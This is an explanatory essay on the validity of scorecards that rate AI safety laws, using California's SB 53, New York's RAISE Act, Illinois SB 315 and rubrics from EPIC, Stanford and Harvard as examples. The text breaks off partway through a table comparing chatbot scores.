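# Do scorecards of AI safety laws measure anything valid?

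## What is being scored, by whom, and what "valid" means

Scorecards of AI safety laws are published ratings that give points, a grade or a rank to AI legislation, the governments that pass it, the lawmakers who vote on it or the companies it regulates. Much of the demand for them comes from the number of bills. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a US research and advocacy group, released a scoring tool for AI bills in June 2024, it pointed to hundreds of new bills in at least 40 states. Few legislators, reporters or voters can read that many, so they may rely on a score instead. A score is a good substitute for reading the bills only if it tracks what the reader cares about, which for an AI safety law is presumably some reduction in harm.

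### One law, four kinds of score

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. A scorecard publisher can grade the text of the law, credit California for passing it, score legislators on their votes, or grade the companies that must obey it.

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) scored the text while it was still a draft. It rated the draft from 0 to 5 on a list of principles and included a table of gaps that later legislation could fill. The draft earned 5 for safety, transparency and accountability, 3 for explainability and 1 for truth. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.1 did the scoring, and the school published the output unedited.

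Alliance for Secure AI (2026), an advocacy group, scores states, with the aim of rewarding those that have put consumer AI protections on the books. The core of its formula is

score = (enacted laws × 3) + pending bills − vetoed bills,

with adjustments for how recent the laws are and how many of six consumer rights they cover. A state with three enacted laws, two pending bills and one veto starts from 10. The group also tags bills that place duties on frontier developers, and SB 53 has at least two of the features that earn the tag: a threshold set in computing power and a duty to report incidents. But the published formula gives no points for the tag. A law on labelling political deepfakes adds as much to a state's base score as a law on catastrophic risk.

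Scorecards of lawmakers are based on roll-call votes. SB 53 cleared its last Senate vote on 13 September 2025 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Any scorecard of California legislators could include that vote, but not all do. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, published its 51st vote record that year to help member firms gauge their legislators' performance. It included several AI bills, on training data, automated decisions and products for children, but left out SB 53. It also counts a legislator who does not vote on a bill it opposes as siding with it, unless the legislator was absent that day, because an abstention hinders passage just as a "no" does. Consumer Federation of California (2025) instead scores the same 120 legislators on bills that it thinks help or harm consumers. The news organisation CalMatters uses all votes rather than a selection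 of bills, and reports how often a legislator's votes align with a given organisation's positions. That figure should include SB 53 wherever the organisation took a position on it.

Some scorecards rate lawmakers only on AI. OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula* describes rating US senators against five principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, using their votes, sponsorships, committee actions and public statements. Those senators had no vote on SB 53 because it is a state law.

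Organizations outside the legislature grade companies. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It gives leading AI developers letter grades so that the public can compare how they handle risk.

These scores can disagree. A legislator can vote for a weak bill, and a company can behave badly in a state with a high-scoring law.

Trackers, unlike scorecards, list and describe laws without saying which is better. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from a professional association for privacy specialists, has a row for SB 53 and columns for types of duty such as assessments, incident reporting and third-party review. A mark in a column means that the law contains that duty, and IAPP does not add up the marks. Readers who want a ranking must decide for themselves which duties matter. Alliance for Secure AI calls its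 site a tracker but ranks states on it, so a site's label is not a reliable guide. A site becomes a scorecard when it adds up the marks, and most problems with validity start at that step.

### The three state laws

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws: California with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315. They cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons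 of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
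| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The three laws are similar because Illinois modelled its law on the other two, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, and because New York moved its bill closer to California's late in the process. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how far New York moved. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. California's SB 53 never had such a ban, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

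At the start of December 2026 only SB 53 is in force, and federal law may displace all three. A White House executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to litigate against state AI laws that the administration finds excessive, and made some federal funding depend on whether states have such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one (preemption), and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption in June 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.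 If such a bill passes, a ranking of states by their AI laws could be based on rules that no longer apply.

### Validity, and its parts

The vocabulary for judging scores comes from psychological and educational testing, where people have long asked whether intelligence tests measure intelligence. A score's construct is what the score is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support interpreting the score as a measure of that construct.

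For AI laws, the construct is often vague. "Strength" could reasonably mean how much a law makes companies disclose or how much it stops them from doing, and one number cannot measure both. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as making developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. That makes it strong on disclosure, but it is much weaker on prevention than the RAISE Act was in June 2025, because SB 53 lets a developer deploy a dangerous model as long as the developer meets the law's other duties.

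A score is reliable if a second scorer, or the same scorer on another day, would arrive at the same score. When an AI model produces the score, the equivalent check is to run the model again. Even careful scorers can disagree. For example, one of the features that earn Alliance for Secure AI's frontier tag is a requirement that an independent party audit a developer's safety claims. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether the models are safe, so two careful readers could disagree about whether this counts. High reliability does not by itself show that a score is valid, since two scorers can agree perfectly about something irrelevant.

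Content validity concerns whether the indicators, the individual items that earn points, cover the construct and nothing outside it. A scorecard of frontier AI laws with no indicator for audits would miss the clearest difference between the Illinois and California laws. If read as a measure of protection against catastrophe, the Stanford framework covers too much. It lists 27 principles as gaps in SB 53, including privacy, accessibility, environmental sustainability and the effect of AI on jobs. These are fair subjects for legislation, but they have little to do with whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

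Separate measures of one construct should also agree, which is called convergent validity. Two groups that each try to measure strictness should both place SB 315 above SB 53, since Illinois adopted most of California's duties and added a yearly audit. Groups with opposite views of regulation can also agree on which laws are strict. *The AI Terrible Ten*, a list of the worst state AI policies according to the free-market American Consumer Institute, names the RAISE Act as the offender among frontier safety laws. If the institute ranked all three state laws in the exact reverse of a safety group's order, that would be decent evidence that both had measured strictness and differed only over whether strictness is good.

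Criterion validity is the extent to which scores track an outcome worth having, such as fewer harms. It is the hardest kind of validity to test and the one that matters most to the public. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the disasters it targets are too rare for any change in their number to show yet. Researchers have to use more immediate outcomes, such as whether companies follow their own frameworks, and even those are hard to observe. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will have to start from press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI opposed making SB 53 the national standard, so it had reason to emphasize this flaw, but the statute does lack an audit requirement.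 Alliance for Secure AI's *The AI Bill of Rights* (2026) makes a broader criticism of consumer AI laws, that most states with requirements do not yet fund anyone to check compliance. The gap between law on paper and law in practice is therefore wide, and for now a statute's score reflects almost entirely its text. Illinois may provide better evidence once its audits begin in 2028.

### Valid for what?

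A scorecard is valid or invalid only for a particular use of its scores. The same rubric (the written list of items and the rules for awarding points) can serve one use well and another badly.

The Stanford analysis scored an August 2025 draft that still required independent audits, and it cites those audits to justify its 5 for accountability. The enacted law doesn't require them. Someone drafting amendments that August could have used the analysis, mainly for its table of gaps. But anyone who quotes the 5 today as a description of California law is wrong about the reason for the score, and probably about the score itself. A score of the RAISE Act based on its June 2025 text would be even more misleading, because that text included a deployment ban that has since been removed.

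A rubric must meet more conditions to rank bills than to help draft them. EPIC's *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024) lists provisions that EPIC thinks effective AI legislation should contain, so that lawmakers, journalists, advocates and academics can judge how strong a bill is. A legislative aide checking whether a bill lacks an enforcement clause mainly needs the list to contain the right items. A journalist who reports that a bill with 70 points is stronger than one with 65 also needs a second scorer to find the same five-point gap, and a point for one provision to be worth as much as a point for any other. The comparison also assumes that high marks on data protection can make up for having no enforcement at all. A checklist can contain all the right provisions without meeting any of these conditions. CalChamber acknowledges the limits of its own instrument, warning that no vote record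 can fully capture a legislator's attitude to business.

### From an idea to a rank

A scorecard goes from an idea about safety to a place in a league table by a series of decisions, and a mistake early on carries through to the end. No choice of weights can rescue an indicator that has nothing to do with the construct. Take a scorecard of frontier AI laws that gives credit for independent audits:

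1. Construct. The publisher decides what the score should stand for, say, how far a law reduces catastrophic risk.
2. Indicators. It chooses what to look for, including a duty to hire an independent auditor.
3. Coding. Someone reads the Illinois statute and decides whether an audit of procedure earns the point in full, in part or not at all.
4. Evidence. The coder works from the bill's text alone, or also looks at what auditors found and what the state did about it.
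5. Weights. The publisher decides how much an audit counts against, for instance, protection for whistleblowers.
6. Total. It adds everything up, and New York's lack of whistleblower protection can vanish behind its quick deadline for reporting incidents.
7. Rank. It sorts the totals, and half a point becomes the difference between first place and second.
8. Response. Legislators and companies see where they stand, and some of them change what they do. The change may be real, or it may only be a better way of collecting points, the danger behind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people gain from scoring well on it.

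## Choosing what to measure

Political scientists have thought hard about how to get from a construct to a list of indicators, because they have spent decades scoring countries for democracy and arguing over the results. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, break the work into four levels, which for AI laws look like this:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. "Safety" can mean protection from biased hiring software or from an engineered pandemic.
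2. The systematized concept is the one meaning a publisher adopts and spells out, say, how far a law lowers the chance that an AI model helps to cause mass deaths.
3. Indicators are what a scorer looks for, such as a deadline for reporting dangerous incidents.
4. Scores are what each law receives: perhaps a full point for New York's 72 hours and half a point for California's 15 days.

If a score looks absurd, the publisher may need to go back and revise the indicator, or even the definition.

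Adcock and Collier call a score valid if it captures the systematized concept, which is the meaning that the publisher chose. They treat whether the publisher chose a good meaning as a separate question, because otherwise a word with five meanings would give five answers to whether a score is valid. Critics of AI scorecards often treat the two questions as one.

Even when the definition is settled, a measure can lack content validity because it omits part of the concept or includes something outside it. The sociologist Pamela Paxton found an omission in several well-known measures of democracy. Their creators defined democracy as including universal suffrage but counted only whether men could vote. The political scientist Tatu Vanhanen scored competition by the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest. Critics objected that this partly measures how many parties a country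 has, which is separate from competition.

The Alliance for Secure AI's ranking of states has Vanhanen's problem, because a formula meant to reward enacted protections also gives points for pending bills. A pending bill shows that legislators are interested but protects nobody, so a state could rise in the ranking without enacting any protections.

Omissions are harder to spot when the missing protection goes by another name. Scholars used to call the United States a late starter in welfare because they looked for European-style programmes and overlooked veterans' benefits and support for mothers. Similarly, a scorecard that counts only AI statutes may mark down a state whose other laws give residents decent protection. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, notes that the attorneys general of Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey have published surveys of older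 laws that already apply to AI. EPIC, which wants far more regulation, agrees that existing civil-rights and consumer law offers meaningful recourse.

### Ten questions for an index

Gisselquist (2013), in *Evaluating governance indexes*, wrote ten questions for people who make or use ratings of how well countries are governed. She had co-written the first two editions of one such rating, the Ibrahim Index of African Governance. She calls six of the questions critical:

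1. What exactly does the index measure?
2. Do the indicators, and the rule for combining them, capture that concept?
3. How good are the data?
4. Can outsiders see and repeat every step?
5. How much do the results change if the data or the design change?
6. Does the index bear on the question its user wants to answer?

The other four, she argues, get more attention than they deserve:

7. Does it capture governance in all its complexity?
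8. Does it behave as theory predicts?
9. How precise are the scores?
10. Are the weights correct?

It may seem odd to put weights last, since they can decide who comes first. Her reason is that "correct" weights would have to come from the concept, and concepts of governance are rarely that specific. One account she discusses makes security the most important thing a state provides. It doesn't tell anyone whether security should count for 30% of a score or 60%. Perhaps a country with no security at all should get zero, however good its schools are. Until the publisher has settled what governance means, nobody can say which of these is right. (Her fifth question still obliges publishers to show how far other weights would move the results.)

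Many publishers skip the first question and use their list of indicators as the definition. Gisselquist criticizes a later edition of the Ibrahim Index, produced after she had left, for doing this. She argues that people disagree about what governance is, but nobody thinks it means 88 indicators in four categories. She accepts that the questions she ranks as less critical may deserve more weight in fields with better data and more developed causal theories. AI law has little good data and few developed causal theories, so her ranking probably holds there too.

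### EPIC's ten parts

EPIC's scorecard is a ten-part checklist. Its published text has no points or weights, though it marks two features as a "bonus". The table below compares each part with SB 53.

| Part | Main demands | Main concern | What SB 53 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | Terms broad enough to cover simple algorithms as well as advanced models | Discrimination, decisions about individuals | Little; it covers only very large models |
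| 2. Baseline requirements | Disclosure of AI-generated content; consent from and payment to creators whose work trains AI | Deception, creators' rights | Nothing |
| 3. Algorithmic discrimination | An outright ban | Discrimination | Nothing |
| 4. Harmful uses | Bans on social scoring, emotion recognition, some facial recognition and nonconsensual deepfakes | Privacy, civil liberties | Nothing |
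| 5. Data minimization | Strict limits on personal data; deletion of training data within two years | Privacy | Nothing |
| 6. Transparency and accountability | Yearly independent audits, public summaries, a halt after a failed audit | Mostly discrimination, some general safety | Some: published frameworks and model reports, but no audit or halt |
| 7. Data security | Protection of personal data; reports of security incidents | Privacy | Some, at a stretch: incident reports, but about catastrophic risks |
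| 8. Unfair practices | No retaliation against consumers or whistleblowers; no manipulative design | Consumer protection | Some: whistleblower protection |
| 9. Individual rights | Explanation, correction, opt-out and human review | Fair treatment of individuals | Nothing |
| 10. Enforcement | Private lawsuits, a strong attorney general, rulemaking powers and funding | All of the above | Some: penalties sought by the attorney general |

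SB 53 would get partial credit in four parts and full credit in none. Many people regard the law as a milestone in AI safety, but it would score poorly because no part is mainly about catastrophe, as the third column shows.

A few items do touch on catastrophic risk. EPIC wants impact assessments to cover foreseeable misuse, and it gives one of its two bonuses for a definition that includes threats to critical infrastructure. Its rule that developers stop using a system that fails an audit is stricter than anything in SB 53. Part 4 also includes a process for banning further technologies, but a technology qualifies only if it doesn't work as advertised or is "more likely than not to cause harm". A model with a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic would fall far below that threshold for harm. The threshold suits systems that cause harm often, such as a face-recognition system that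 misidentifies people every week, and would not cover disasters that are unlikely but enormous.

None of this is a defect if the scorecard is used as EPIC intended. EPIC describes the contents as minimum standards for commercial AI and automated decisions, says it had comprehensive bills in mind, and warns that some provisions won't be relevant to narrow ones. SB 53 is a narrow bill. But if the scorecard were used to judge protection against catastrophe, it would have the same fault as the Stanford framework, because a thorough law on hiring software could earn credit in nearly every part without changing the risk of a bioweapon.

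### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was much closer to the kind of law EPIC had in mind. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. Companies using "high-risk" systems would have had to assess the systems' impact every year and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination, according to a summary on the New Mexico Legislature's website.

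On EPIC's rubric, the Act would earn credit for those duties but lose some elsewhere. It relied on a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, which is not enough on its own under the rubric. Only the attorney general could enforce it, whereas EPIC wants people to be able to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised the Act for leaving enforcement to the attorney general, arguing that no agency can pursue every violation. Still, EPIC signed a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), that welcomed Colorado's "steps toward careful AI regulation".

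The "AI Terrible Ten", which the American Consumer Institute produced with R Street, puts the same Act first among the worst ideas in state AI policy. The list ranks categories of law and gives an example of each, and Colorado's Act is the example for laws on AI fairness and bias. R Street objects that terms like "substantial factor" and "consequential decisions" are too vague for companies to follow, and that other states have been copying them. It also quotes Governor Jared Polis, who signed the Act while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime".

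If both sides hired the same flawless coder, they would agree that the Act required yearly impact assessments, covered a wide range of decisions and did not let individuals sue. But EPIC would count the assessments in the Act's favour, and R Street would count them against it. Clearer instructions or a second coder would make the findings more reliable but would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what makes a law good.

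Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June, so the original never will, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted. The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). That deletion lowers Colorado's standing on EPIC's rubric and should improve R Street's view of the state. People on different sides could still agree that the original was demanding. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

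The R Street and EPIC scorecards are not quite opposites, so reversing one would not put them on a common scale. R Street opposes frontier AI laws partly because it thinks catastrophic risks should be left to federal officials, who have the security clearances to assess them. A state could avoid most complaints about cost by requiring very little of developers and still face this objection. The only related item in EPIC's rubric is an opposing one, that federal bills should not override more protective state rules.

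### Strict, broad, good or effective

People who call an AI law "strong" could mean at least four things, and the same law can do well on one and badly on the others:

- Strictness is how much a law demands or forbids, and how heavily it punishes.
- Coverage is how many systems, companies and harms it reaches.
- Quality is how good the law is overall, once someone has weighed its benefits against its costs and its effects on people's rights.
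- Expected reduction in risk is how much harm it prevents on average. For each harm, take the chance of it without the law, subtract the chance with the law, and multiply by how bad the harm would be. Then add up the results.

A good way to tell such ideas apart is to test them on an awkward case. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell did this with the claim that a democracy is secure if it has survived severe crises. By that standard, some Latin American democracies would have counted as more secure than those of southern Europe. O'Donnell thought this absurd and rejected the standard.

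Nevada's AB 406 shows the problem with ranking AI safety laws by strictness. The law is sixth on the Terrible Ten, and R Street describes it as in effect a ban on AI mental health care. A ban is about as strict as a law can get, but this one covers very little, and restricting therapy chatbots in Nevada does nothing to prevent a pandemic or cyberattack. A ranking of "the strongest AI safety laws" that rewards strictness would still put AB 406 above SB 53, which forbids very little but applies to the companies that build the most capable models.

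It is unclear whether the ban serves even its own purpose. R Street says it endangers lives because there are too few human therapists, but doesn't estimate how many lives. The ban could also save lives if the chatbots give dangerous advice. The net effect depends on what people do when they can't use a chatbot, which can't be learned from the statute. So a coder can establish that the law is strict without knowing whether it reduces or increases harm.

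A strict law can reduce risk much less than a mild one, as a hypothetical example shows. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a mild law that cuts that chance by a tenth saves 100 lives a year on average. A harsh law might reliably prevent five deaths a year. If the goal is to save lives, the mild law is 20 times better. Nobody knows how much SB 53 reduces the chance of a disaster, or has a good way to find out.

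Publishers have a strong incentive to measure something easier than expected reduction in risk. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation around the world, classifies laws by eleven features, with reach, enforcement and sanctions as separate entries. It includes only features that can be assessed "without excessive discretion". That rule is sensible for a taxonomy and keeps strictness separate from coverage, but it also excludes expected reduction in risk. A scorecard built the same way is fine as long as its publisher doesn't describe the total as a measure of safety. EPIC comes close to this mistake by offering its rubric both as a test of a bill's "strength" and as a list of what "effective" legislation should contain, as if strength and effectiveness were the same.

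### The argument over the World Bank's indicators

Publishers of governance ratings have argued over how much definition and proof they owe readers. The dispute centred on the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank publishes for more than 200 economies. They combine surveys and expert ratings into scores on six dimensions, including the rule of law and control of corruption. Gisselquist notes that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used four of the six scores to help decide which countries qualified for its money.

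*What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (Thomas 2009) argued that nobody had shown that the indicators measured what they were supposed to. This was a more basic problem than the bias and poor comparability that earlier critics had complained about. If the indicators didn't measure what they were supposed to, researchers were relying on "wrong data, rather than poor data". Part of Thomas's argument was that the definitions had no proper grounding in theory. For example, the "Voice and Accountability" dimension seems to take "voice" from a famous book by the economist Albert Hirschman, but its creators never explained how accountability fits in.

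The indicators' creators, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, rejected the whole test the same year in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”* (2009). They argued that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, so waiting for one would stop every attempt to measure it. They said there was "free entry" into the market for indicators, and anyone with a better definition could build a rival. They also complained that Thomas had spent three years on the critique without using their freely available data to show that any score was wrong.

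They argued against judging a measure by its convergent validity, which they took to mean that it correlates with whatever theory says it should. Suppose someone theorised that countries early in the alphabet, such as Australia and Austria, are less corrupt than those late in it, such as Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Bank's corruption scores would fail the test, because their correlation with alphabetical order is −0.06, while a "measure" of corruption based on each country's three-letter code would pass, with a correlation of 0.85. More seriously, if researchers choose the corruption measure that correlates best with national income, they can no longer use it to find out whether corruption makes countries poor, because they have already assumed the answer.

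That danger is real, and it is why Gisselquist puts agreement with theory among her less critical questions. But the alphabet example works only because the theory is silly. A sensible test uses relationships that people already have good reason to believe. The argument also doesn't address the complaint about definitions, which Gisselquist considers arguably the indicators' main weakness. Kaufmann and Kraay had made the same kind of complaint themselves in 2008, when they called the Ibrahim Index an "extreme example" of mixing up governance with development. They were in effect objecting that it included something from outside the concept.

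Thomas had shown that the indicators' validity was unproven, not that they were wrong. Still, when scores help decide who gets aid, the publisher should be more responsible for testing them than the critics. The World Bank has since done some of that work. A revision led by a new team, described in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), kept the six dimensions after consulting outside experts, tightened the screening of sources and moved some indicators between dimensions. The Bank still does not combine the six into one score, partly because a combined score would be too broad to interpret. A single AI law score that mixed deepfakes, data deletion and bioweapons would be at least as hard to interpret.

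### When a biased rubric is a valid one

Anyone can publish a scorecard of AI laws, and groups with very different politics have done so, each using its own definition of a good law. A scorecard can still validly measure whether a law meets its publisher's definition. In the same way, a building inspector can validly measure whether a house meets the fire code even if the people who wrote the code were wrong about fires.

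The best defence of EPIC's rubric is that its standard is explicit. EPIC publishes the standard in full and names its sources, which include the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, and a civil-rights bill drafted by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Anyone can see that EPIC favours private lawsuits and dislikes facial recognition. If careful coders apply the rubric consistently, the result is a valid measure of how closely a bill matches what EPIC wants. Freedom House, a US group that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, does something similar. It defines freedom more narrowly than most people would, and Gisselquist thinks this works well because the definition is explicit and tied to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

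The other side can use the same defence. The American Consumer Institute says openly that freedom should be the default and repression the exception, so a high place on its list can be a fair sign that a law violates that principle. Both groups can be right about Colorado by their own standards. The defence would also cover company grades that reward agreement with the Future of Life Institute's own views, provided readers know what the grades reward.

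A law's agreement with a standard is evidence of safety only if there is reason to think that laws meeting the standard prevent more harm, and publishers rarely argue for this. A reporter could truthfully write that SB 53 meets few of EPIC's minimum standards, but would need evidence from outside the rubric to write that the law is weak on safety.

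## Turning the text of a law into points

Once a publisher has chosen its indicators, a coder reads each law and decides how many points it earns. This step, called coding, takes judgment, because the coder has to pick a version of the text, work out what it requires and fit the answer to a scale that may be only a few words long. The published details of two rubrics for AI laws, one hosted by Stanford and one by Harvard, are enough for outsiders to follow much of the process.

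### Stanford's formula

For each of its principles, Stanford Law School's analysis of SB 53 combines four kinds of evidence:

- Obligations: enforceable provisions, which the coder finds through verbs such as "shall" and "must".
- Enforcement: explicit ways of making developers meet those obligations.
- Definition: how closely the bill's meaning matches the definition of the principle.
- Keywords: how many words from that definition turn up in the bill.

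The formula is

score = 5 × (0.40 × obligations + 0.30 × enforcement + 0.20 × definition + 0.10 × keywords).

The result is rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. A bill with no obligations under a principle can score at most 1 on it. The analysis also has "zero-score guardrails" for missing critical elements but doesn't identify those elements.

Nor does it give the range of the four components. The natural reading is 0 to 1, which makes the maximum score 5. On that reading, some hypothetical laws would score as follows:

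| Hypothetical law | Obligations | Enforcement | Definition | Keywords | Raw score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks except for enforcement, where it has none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Full duties and enforcement, but none of the expected wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Half the duties, full marks otherwise | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| No duties, full marks otherwise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 (capped) |

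So a law that nobody can enforce gets 4 out of 5 unless a guardrail applies. The second row is stranger, because definition and keywords together weigh 0.30, the same as enforcement, so a law loses as much for using unfamiliar words as for having no penalties.

The draft of SB 53 received these ten scores:

| Principle | Score | Cites the draft's audit section? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | No |
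| Transparency | 5 | No, but mentions audit summaries |
| Accountability | 5 | Yes |
| Governance | 4 | Yes |
| Security | 4 | No |
| Robustness | 3 | No |
| Explainability | 3 | No |
| Track record | 2 | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | 2 | No |
| Truth | 1 | Yes |

The published output gives these totals without the component values, so nobody can redo the arithmetic. But a 5 needs a raw score of at least 4.5, so the obligations component must have been at least 0.75 and enforcement at least two-thirds. It is unclear whether a bill that leaves enforcement to the attorney general deserves that much for enforcement. The method's only instruction is to look for "explicit enforcement mechanisms", which seems to test whether penalties exist rather than whether they are large enough to worry a company with billions in revenue.

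### The wrong version of the bill

The analysis doesn't name the version of SB 53 that it scored, but it lists a section 22757.14 with "independent third-party audit requirements". Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported on 16 July that an Assembly committee had approved the bill after adding mandatory audits. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a tracker's page for the bill, dates the next version to 17 July and the two after that to 2 and 5 September. A scoring done in late August therefore almost certainly used the July text.

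Even in that text, the audits would not have begun until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The Stanford formula has no term for when a duty begins, so an audit more than four years away could score as many points as one due next month.

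The signed law does not require such audits, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a model, it must also summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

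"Accountability 5" therefore describes a bill that never became law. The enacted law would still score 5 if the draft had full marks on every component and the audits made up exactly a quarter of its obligations on accountability, because deleting them would lower the raw score from 5 to 4.5, which rounds up. It would score 4 or below if the audits counted for more than a quarter or the draft had lost marks anywhere else. Nobody can tell which score is right without the component values.

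Other parts of the analysis are also out of date. The draft sent incident reports to the attorney general, but the enacted law sends them to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In giving a 3 for robustness, the analysis credits "testing procedures for dangerous capabilities", but Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the signed law refers to "assessments" and does not mandate specific tests. The analysis also praises the draft for removing a fixed computing threshold of 10^26 operations from its opening findings, calling this more flexible, but the enacted law uses that same threshold to define a frontier model.

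Claude may have coded the July text correctly, so these errors are not necessarily misreadings. Bills change most in their last weeks, which is also when legislators and reporters are most likely to look up a score. Scorecard publishers should therefore print the date of the coded version next to each score and code the bill again when it is signed.

### Harvard's rubric

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for scoring AI policies on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Its appendix, *Policy Attributes and Rubrics*, on the preprint site Research Square, divides safety and security into seven items. They are listed below with SB 53's scores from the team's main method.

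| Item | Weight | SB 53 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation before release | 25% | 55.70 |
| Incident reporting and transparency | 15% | 62.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | 53.92 |
| Human oversight and accountability | 15% | 52.60 |
| Whistleblower protections | 10% | 58.28 |
| Third-party audits and compliance | 10% | 47.67 |
| Physical and individual safety | 10% | 53.76 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 55.28 |

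The main method does not ask anyone, human or machine, what the law requires. It compares meanings:

1. A program cuts the law into overlapping passages of 200 words.
2. An AI model turns each passage, and the definition of each item, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding).
3. The program measures how similar each passage is to each definition.
4. For each item it keeps the score of the closest passage, and then it applies the weights.

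The scores show whether a law covers a subject, but not what the law does about it. The paper says they measure "topical presence rather than legal operative force". A clause exempting developers from audits could match the definition of an audit about as well as a clause requiring audits.

The 0–100 scale is also easy to misread. SB 53 scores lowest on audits, as it should, but 47.67 looks like nearly half marks for something the law doesn't require. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, got 36.51 for AI safety and security. Across all the documents, safety scores ran only from about 29 to 62, so a score in the thirties can mean that a law has nothing to do with AI safety.

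At the top of the range, an international management standard from ISO scored 61.75, Colorado's 2024 AI Act scored 60.69, and the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST scored 59.70. All three scored higher than SB 53, although the ISO and NIST documents are voluntary and the Colorado act was mainly about discrimination. These scores are plausible as measures of how much each document discusses testing, oversight and risk. The paper never presents them as a ranking of how well each document protects people from dangerous AI, which would be absurd.

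SB 53 is in the dataset twice, once under safety and once under industrial policy, probably because it also plans a public computing cluster. Its safety score is 55.28 in one entry and 43.87 in the other. The team may have used different parts or versions of the text for each entry. The 11.41-point difference is about a third of the range of all safety scores, and nearly twice the gap between SB 53 and the ISO standard.

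### Asking chatbots to score the law

The Harvard team also gave the rubric to six commercial language models, to imitate how a busy policy analyst might use them. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert policy analyst, defines each item with typical legal phrases and synonyms, and sets out this scale:

- 0: the bill doesn't deal with the item
- 25: a weak or token mention
- 50: explicit coverage of middling strength
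- 75: "strong, detailed provisions"
- 100: a main focus of the bill, with duties that can be enforced

The model returns a score and a justification for each item, and a weighted total for each subject. For safety, the models' totals for SB 53 and for Colorado's Act were:

| Scorer | SB 53 | Colorado AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.75 | 50 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 67.5 | 32.5 |
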